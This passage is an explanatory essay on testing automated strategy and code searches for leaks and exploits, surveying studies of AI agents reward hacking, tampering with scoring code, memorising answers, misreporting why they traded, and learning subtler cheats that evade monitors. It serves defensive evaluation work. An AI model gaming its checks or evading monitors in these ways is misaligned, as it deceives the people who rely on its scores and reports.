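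The next step is paper trading, with live prices and imaginary money, which rules out look-ahead. If a strategy that scored 12 has no edge, about seven trading days should show it. The owner should time-stamp every decision and leave the program unchanged during the trial, since each change starts a new test.

Paper trading still relies on assumed prices, so the last check is to trade with a little real money and compare the price of each trade with the assumed price. The broker's records are better evidence than what an agent reports about its trades. Ren and colleagues list failures of trading agents that are visible only in records the agent does not control, including cases where agents misstated why they had traded.

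A small trial can mislead because small orders barely move prices. Wang's benchmark estimates market impact as the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of daily trading volume. For a stock with a volatility of 1.8%, an order for a millionth of the day's volume would cost about 0.2 basis points, but an order for 1% of it would cost 18. The strategy in the worked example breaks even at a cost of 10.5 basis points, so even if its signal had been valid, it could have made money in the trial and lost money at full size.

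### The same logic in other programs

Running the candidate before the reference program would have exposed the Sakana kernel that picked up PyTorch's answer from memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that KernelBench ran the reference first, which gave candidates a chance to find the answer. If a candidate's output becomes wrong when it runs first, it probably depended on the reference. Each trial needs new inputs, because otherwise the answer from the previous trial may still be in memory. *KernelZero* (2026) runs each candidate in its own process and gives it a separate copy of the inputs.

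Random inputs can reveal a program that has memorised its answers, much as random prices reveal a leaky backtest. Lin and colleagues found kernels that stored an answer and returned it when the input's memory address matched. The researchers therefore vary the inputs and move them to a new address before each timed run.

Random inputs miss many faults when they are too similar. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in correct GPU programs and kept the 7,384 faulty versions that at least one known input exposed. KernelBench's random inputs missed 16.9% of them, and more inputs of the same kind would still miss many of these. For example, one common operation replaces negative numbers with zero. A program that skips it still gives the right answer if all the inputs are positive, as they were in this test. In another task, the correct outputs were so close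 to zero that a program returning only zeros passed.

Harsher inputs can also make a test reject correct programs, because correct programs round numbers in different ways and very large inputs can magnify the differences. When Du and colleagues rebuilt a published test that used such inputs, it rejected correct programs 107 times. Two carefully chosen inputs per problem worked much better, catching 94.8% of faults that had not been used to choose them.

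Another way to test a suspected cause is to remove it. According to the US standards agency NIST, the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. The fall supports the diagnosis, although the block may also have removed some legitimate help.

For programs, hidden tests serve as the evaluation window. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and held back up to ten tests for each. Fourteen solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. On inspection, seven were reward hacks, three were rough shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other shortcuts passed all the visible and hidden tests.

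*SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking by the gap between visible and hidden pass rates. The gap is easy to compute, but this measure would have counted Gabor and colleagues' four honest failures as reward hacking.

On GSO, a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software libraries, up to 30% of a model's attempts were exploits that the correctness tests missed. The benchmark's detector prompts GPT-5 several times to compare a model's code with an expert's and takes the majority verdict. In one case, a model's code had to determine whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but it checked only the first, middle and last. It would accept the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 and return the wrong rows, but none of the tests contained a list like that. The developers tuned the detector by checking hundreds of flagged cases by hand, which does not show how many exploits it misses.

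### Detectors that read the agent's work

METR compared two ways of choosing which runs to inspect. One was to look for anomalously high scores, and the other was to have a language model read each run and report suspected cheating. On a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both methods found two exploits, the language model alone found two more, and the score filter alone found one more.

The two methods together found five exploits: three by score and four by reading, with two found both ways. If the methods missed exploits independently, the likely total would be about 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, leaving one that neither method found. This estimate is very rough with so few cases, and it is probably too low because subtle exploits are hard to find by either method.

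Both methods gave many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose runs for human review. The score filter also misses exploits where scores are capped. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so an exploit there gets the same full mark as an honest solution. The filter also misses exploits that fail. When METR read every run on the three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed exploits, it found far more attempts.

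Later detectors are more accurate, at least on short and clear cases. In the experiment by Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known exploits on the clearly specified problems. On the nine ambiguous problems, it wrongly flagged two solutions and missed two known exploits. The researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand but only spot-checked the others, so these figures could leave out an exploit that fooled every method.

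*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 5,021 cases from several sources. The best classified about 93% correctly. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long runs in which an agent used tools. Those runs also involved different tasks and types of exploit, so length may not be the reason.

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. One of the best models in that test wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest cases. If it also caught 90% of exploits, and 0.7% of runs contained one, as METR found for o3 on HCAST, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real.

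An honest failure can also look like an exploit. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent sees a score equal to the share of listed orders it has marked complete. It can raise this score by removing orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. In three scripted runs, two exploits and one honest failure, the visible score was 100% although only half the orders were right. To tell the runs apart, Kezendirane undid the suspected manipulation and recomputed the score, which fell to 50% in the exploits and stayed at 100% in the honest failure.

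The same task shows how much a detector's results depend on the model and the prompt. A small agent attempted one of these exploits in 14 of 60 runs, and another 35 runs were honest failures.

| Detector | Exploit attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, manipulation defined by its effect | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, manipulation defined as two listed actions | 13 | 20 |
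| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, manipulation defined by its effect | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

The fixed rules did best because Kezendirane wrote them for exactly these two exploits. In a new exploit, the agent added orders to the list and completed those. Gemini usually described this correctly but never flagged it in 30 runs. In a repeat of the experiment, the smaller Llama model flagged all 25 runs, but its explanations described things that had not happened. Either model could therefore mislead an owner who reads only the verdict.

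Using judges with opposite tasks can reduce such errors. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* gave each of 3,810 successful runs to one judge and then to a second that argued for the opposite verdict. A third model settled disagreements. This process changed 7.9% of the verdicts. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. The system matched their labels on all 31 runs where they agreed with each other, but this comparison leaves out the eight they disagreed on, which were the hardest.

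### The cost of rejecting a genuine discovery

Strict checks also reject good strategies, and the missed profits go unnoticed. To measure this loss, a researcher has to know which candidates are good, so Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, planted real effects in artificial returns. Each simulated search had 40 candidates, five of which had a constant advantage. Zheng compared a plain search, which always accepts the candidate with the best Sharpe ratio in 322 days of data, with one that applies four gates. A candidate had to make money in at least three of four sub-periods, stay profitable without its five best days, have enough data for its average return, and reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95.

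| Planted advantage per year | Plain search picks a worthless candidate | Gates accept any candidate | Accepted candidate is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 20% | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 40% | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 81% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The gates could reduce the number of false discoveries just by accepting fewer candidates, so Zheng added a control that accepted the plain search's choice at random, at the same rate as the gates. Random acceptance doesn't change the error rate on average, so the gates have to beat the plain search's error rate, which is 24% in the second row. In that row they accepted about 19 candidates in 400 searches and none was worthless, which would happen only about once in 200 times if they chose no better than chance. In the first row they accepted about seven, too few to distinguish an error rate of 40% from one of 59%. Zheng's summary that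 gates eliminate false discoveries when effects are weak therefore holds for the second row but not for the first.

The price was high. With an advantage of 20% a year, the plain search found a real strategy in 76% of searches and the gated one in fewer than 5%. Zheng does not weigh the two kinds of error against each other, but the table allows it. If a real strategy gains G and a worthless one loses C, the gates are better when

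0.047G > 0.757G − 0.243C

which means that C must be at least 2.9 times G. With an advantage of 10%, the gates pay off once C exceeds about 0.7 times G. With 40%, C would have to be roughly 40 times G. Someone about to invest a large sum might accept the first two conditions. Someone choosing which ideas deserve another week of research probably should not.

A gate can also reject everything because of a design mistake. In simulations where all the strategies rose and fell with the market, Zheng at first applied the gates to total returns. The market's swings hid the strategies' own results, and the gates rejected every candidate, including real ones with a t-statistic of 4. After Zheng subtracted the market's return, the gates accepted a real strategy of that strength in 98% of searches. If Zheng hadn't planted real strategies in the simulations, the earlier rejections would have seemed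 to result from poor candidates.

These gates test for luck, so a strategy with a leak would pass them easily. But an owner can use the same method to check the leak tests, by planting in artificial prices a leak-free signal that predicts only the next day's return. The signal should pass the test that alters future data and fail the test that delays trades by a day. If it fails both, the altered-data test is faulty, and if it passes both, the delay probably did not take effect.

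A check can also fail simply because there was too little data. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, describes an automated research program built to avoid false discoveries and acknowledges that avoiding them does not make true ones easy to find. One of the program's studies had 46 days of data from the prediction market Kalshi. Over a period that short, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is more than 2, so even an excellent strategy could look worthless.

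## How to build a test that leaves less to exploit

Checks on a finished search find a flaw only after some candidate has exploited it. A tester can also limit in advance what candidates can read and change. The simplest limit is an instruction, but agents often break instructions. In *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four AI coding agents built backtests for a simulated investor played by a language model. The investor told them the latest date they could use data from, and accepted the result in 35 sessions. In 15 of those sessions, the study's checks flagged data from after that date, or trades filled before their signal, though missing files may explain some of these failures. A written rule against leakage also did little in the experiment by Prasad and colleagues.

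Gencay calls a prompt to avoid look-ahead a weak guardrail because the agent can still access the future data. An agent may ignore the instruction, and even an agent that tries to follow it can misalign two columns by accident.

Technical locks work better, but each protects only what it covers. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave language models three machine-learning tasks in which they could edit the code that computed their score. In scripted attacks, locking the scoring code stopped tampering but still let a program train on the test answers. Blocking access to the answers prevented that training but not the tampering, so stopping both attacks took both locks. Without a script, the models tampered with the scoring code in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. Locking the code ended successful tampering, and typical run time rose by 25 to 31%. The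 models were small and weak, so stronger ones might look for routes that neither lock covers.

### Strategies built from approved parts

Gencay's program goes further than a lock, because the language model never writes code. The model builds a strategy by choosing features from a register, such as 252-day momentum, and combining them with arithmetic, comparisons, rolling statistics and lags. A lag of k days replaces today's value x(t) with x(t − k). The program accepts only lags of zero or more, since a lag of −1 would give x(t + 1), tomorrow's value. The register also contains tomorrow's return, which Gencay needed for the oracle, but the model can't select it.

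The program applies the one-day delay between signal and position whatever the model proposes. It scores every candidate with the same function, which also records the trial, so neither the model nor the researcher can leave failed attempts out of the count.

These rules are enough because if every permitted operation uses only values from day t or earlier, any combination of them does too. A reviewer therefore has to check a few dozen operations once, instead of every strategy a model might build from them.

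The restrictions also made the search more productive. Gencay's program checks each choice as the model makes it and returns an error message that the model can act on. With this feedback, 99 of GPT-4.1's 100 proposals were valid. An earlier version let the model submit whole strategies without such checks, and all 60 proposals contained invalid names or settings.

### A leak that a reviewer missed

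*AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two research systems with a similar design, one for cryptocurrency signals and one for neural networks that predict American stock returns. People fix the data splits, the features, the labels (the returns to predict) and the evaluator before the search begins. In the stock system, an agent can only propose a change to a configuration file, such as a different network layer or training setting. Sealed code then trains the network and scores it.

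The main reason for the seal is that the systems use records of past experiments to choose new ones. If a leak produces a high score, the system stores the experiment as a success, and later proposals build on the error.

An earlier version of AQuA let an agent write its own features and had a second agent review them for look-ahead. One feature was meant to show how much of a day's trading had already happened:

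volume from the open until now ÷ total volume for the day

The reviewer approved the feature because a ratio of past volume sounds harmless. But the ratio was calculated by dividing by the day's total volume, which nobody knows at 11 a.m., so a low ratio at that hour reveals that heavy trading is still to come. The researchers became suspicious when forecasts using the feature were far more accurate than those from similar features, and a manual audit found the mistake. Dividing by the average volume of the previous 20 days would have been legitimate, and AQuA's approved operations now allow that kind of calculation.

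Guo and colleagues conclude that an AI reviewer can share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. This also matters for search systems such as Vesper, a program that evolves algorithms, described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026). In Vesper, a separate agent inspects each high-scoring candidate, and suspected exploits are excluded from breeding. This addresses the same danger of an error spreading, but Vesper would still breed from any exploit that the agent failed to recognise.

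### Proving that later data have no influence

Fonseca turns the absence of look-ahead into a property that a program can verify. Let I and I′ be two versions of the data that agree on everything available by time t and may differ in any way afterwards. A trading system is free of look-ahead if, for every t and every such pair,

decision at t using I = decision at t using I′

Rerunning a backtest with altered future data tests this equation for a few dates and alterations. Fonseca's checker covers all dates and alterations without running the backtest, by tracking when information becomes available.

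Every piece of data has two dates, the one it describes and the one on which someone could first have known it. A company's profit for the quarter ending 31 March might become public on 25 April. The checker gives each calculation a bound b, the latest date on which any of its inputs became available:

b(result) = the latest of b(input 1), …, b(input n)

The checker accepts a decision at time t only if the bound b on the data behind it satisfies b ≤ t. Suppose a strategy divides the 9 April share price by a quarterly profit whose bound is 25 April. The ratio also has a bound of 25 April, so the checker rejects a 10 April trade that uses it. Relabelling the profit as March data doesn't change the result, because the bound is attached to the value.

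The check takes a single pass through the program, and Fonseca proves that no system it accepts has look-ahead. The proof requires that availability dates come from a schedule or a record and do not depend on the data's values. Most backtests meet this condition.

Fonseca also tried the checker on 53 small systems, most of them designed to mislead detectors. It caught all 33 leaks, while a detector that altered future data missed 18 and one that compared shifted windows of data missed all 33. But the checker also rejected 15 of the 20 clean systems. Some of those subtracted a future value from itself, which always gives zero, but the checker tracks only which values enter a calculation. Because Fonseca built the cases to be difficult, these rates don't show how the tools would perform on ordinary backtests.

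The proof assumes that the recorded dates are correct. If a data supplier stamps an evening headline with that morning's time, the checker will accept a strategy that trades on it at noon. The proof applies only to systems written in Fonseca's notation or faithfully translated into it, so it doesn't cover an ordinary Python backtest. It also doesn't cover what a language model retains from its training.

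### A holdout that opens once

None of these designs prevents selection luck if a researcher uses the evaluation window repeatedly. Zhang's program divides the data into a discovery period, a validation period and a final holdout, and it opens the holdout only once. It writes a permanent record before opening it, so the attempt is used up even if the program then crashes.

Zhang's program also replaces the single score with a list of conditions that a strategy must meet at every stage. These include a profit after both normal and higher costs, enough trades, and a positive lower bound when the program resamples the weekly results. With one combined score, a very high profit could make up for too few trades. The program also rejects near-copies of earlier proposals, so 50 trials test 50 different ideas.

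In one search, a language model proposed a rule for selling options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. On some Mondays and Tuesdays, the strategy collected a payment for covering part of the fund's losses that day. A second option capped the strategy's possible losses.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 19 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
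| Net profit per trade, as a share of the maximum payout | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

The strategy met every condition in the first two periods. In the holdout it met eight of nine and made a small profit, but it lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it. A program that accepted any strategy with a validation score above 3 would have approved it.

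The holdout result does not show the strategy is worthless. If the ratios are annual, six months of data give a standard error of about 1.4. A strategy with a true ratio of 2 would score 0.26 or less about one time in nine. A true ratio near 3 is much less likely. Strategies that sell options also tend to have rare, large losses, which make a short record even less reliable.

A single-use holdout, like any evaluation window, can't expose look-ahead that is present in every period, so Zhang also restricts what the model can express. An earlier version ran the model's Python code in a protected environment. The current version accepts only a short form that specifies an entry time, a condition based on earlier prices and one of two option trades.

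### Google's advice for AlphaEvolve

Similar precautions apply outside trading. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users of AlphaEvolve, the system that found the faster way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices. Two of the three risks it lists concern the scoring formula. If the objective adds up several sub-scores, the search may raise the easiest one and neglect the rest, so the guide suggests lowering that one's weight. If the objective subtracts a penalty for breaking a constraint, breaking it may still raise the total score. For example, a forbidden shortcut that adds 10 points and brings a 4-point penalty still gains 6 points. The guide recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, a written statement that such solutions are invalid. An evaluator that gives them no score would be more reliable than the statement.

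The third risk is a candidate that exploits the evaluator. The guide recommends keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see, blocking functions that give access to the computer, and checking that the code outside the editable block has not changed. It also suggests running each program twice on the same input to catch programs that rely on random variation, and suspecting any that finish within microseconds. A program that looks up a stored answer would return the same answer both times, but might be caught by its speed. The guide also recommends fixed random seeds, which make scores repeatable but allow a search to tune its programs to those seeds. Testing the winners on held-out data afterwards, as the guide advises, helps to expose this.

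People who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics still regularly ran into exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that an AI critic caught many common loopholes before a search began, but others appeared during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Users succeeded by running a short trial, seeing what the search exploited, and restarting it with a better objective.

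### What the restrictions cost and what they miss

A small vocabulary excludes good ideas along with bad ones. Gencay's main searches left out news and company accounts, so their failure to find a convincing strategy is only weak evidence against strategies that use that information. An owner can add a new operation, but someone then has to check it as carefully as the old ones, because every later strategy may use it.

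For the same reason, a bug in the trusted code can do more damage than a bug in one candidate. The whole search can benefit from it, and no candidate's code will look wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that AQuA still depends on correct operations, preprocessing and timestamps. They also rely on the people running it not to look at data from the test period, although anyone with access could.

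Validation conditions catch only the faults their author thought of. In one of Zhang's studies, an overnight options strategy passed every condition, yet 56% of its profit came from the general rise of the market. In another, the only one of 138 hypotheses about bitcoin prediction markets to succeed used trading volume from the same period it was supposed to predict. Zhang later added rules against both problems.

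All of these designs still rely on assumed costs and fills. Zhang's program rejected two candidates because they failed at double the assumed cost, although nobody had measured the actual cost. Zhang now requires that measurement before anyone opens a holdout.

### Whether AQuA's own score is suspicious

Guo and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 2.50 for AQuA's stock strategy on data from 2021 to 2025. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, a score of 2.50 would mean a 41% chance of a flaw, and a score of 2.00 a 9% chance. But that example describes strategies that make few independent bets. AQuA's network predicts each stock's return over the next 30 minutes, and a trading year has about 3,300 half-hours. A strategy with that many chances to trade can plausibly score higher, so 2.50 justifies a closer look but is not strong evidence of a flaw.

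The lower figure of about 2.00 is the better estimate because it comes from a walk-forward test, which moves through the period and sets every parameter using only earlier data. Guo and colleagues label it "no hindsight", which suggests that some hindsight helped the strategy reach 2.50. Over five years, a ratio of 2.00 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 4.5, too high for luck in a single test. The strategy also made money in all five years, with ratios from 1.7 to 3.5. That consistency does not rule out a leak or an underestimated cost, since either would also be present every year.

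The trading assumptions deserve the most attention. The network's forecasts have a correlation of 0.0843 with actual returns. For a stock with a daily volatility of 1.8%, the standard deviation over half an hour is about 0.5%, or 50 basis points. A forecast one standard deviation above its average then predicts a gain of

0.0843 × 50 ≈ 4 basis points

The simulation charges 2 basis points for trading. The strategy trades only on stronger forecasts, which may raise its average gain per trade, but an error of a few basis points in the assumed prices could still remove much of the profit.

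Such an error is possible even without look-ahead. The most informative single input was the return over the past five minutes. It correlated negatively with the next return, so stocks that had just risen tended to fall. Recorded trades alternate between the higher price buyers pay and the lower price sellers receive. If the data use those prices, some of the apparent reversals are only moves between the two, and no trader could profit from them. Guo and colleagues do not disclose the exact features or labels, so outsiders can't check this.

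AQuA's safeguards make a leak written by the agent less likely. They give no assurance about fills, and nobody has yet traded the strategy live. If the strategy had no advantage, about a year of live trading would put its results two standard errors below a ratio of 2.00.

### Repairing the flaw or penalising the agent

When a tester catches an agent exploiting a flaw, one response is to penalise the agent and another is to repair the flaw. METR prefers repair, because penalties reach only the exploits that a monitor detects. Suppose, for illustration, that honest work earns 5 points and an exploit earns 10 if it goes unnoticed, but loses 10 if the monitor catches it. The monitor catches 90% of obvious exploits and 10% of subtle ones. The average rewards are then

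obvious exploit: 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8

subtle exploit: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

Training on these rewards discourages obvious exploits but makes subtle ones more rewarding than honest work. If the tester instead repairs the scoring code so that neither kind of exploit is rewarded, honest work gets the highest reward. METR cites OpenAI research in which models trained not to exploit a task sometimes learned to cheat in ways that were harder to detect, but METR also calls for more experiments.

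A search can have the same effect without training the agent. In the earlier trend-rule example, suppose the owner of the misaligned backtester discards every strategy that scores above 5. That removes the one-day rule, which scores 21, but the new winner is the 20-day rule, which scores 2.9 because of the same bug. Correcting the index would remove the false profit from both.

Repair is harder, as METR acknowledges, because someone has to understand the exploit well enough to prevent it, and the new scoring code may contain another loophole. A monitor still helps find what needs repair. If a system learns from its own records, as AQuA does, its owner also has to rescore earlier candidates after each repair. Otherwise, stored successes that depended on the old flaw will continue to guide the search.
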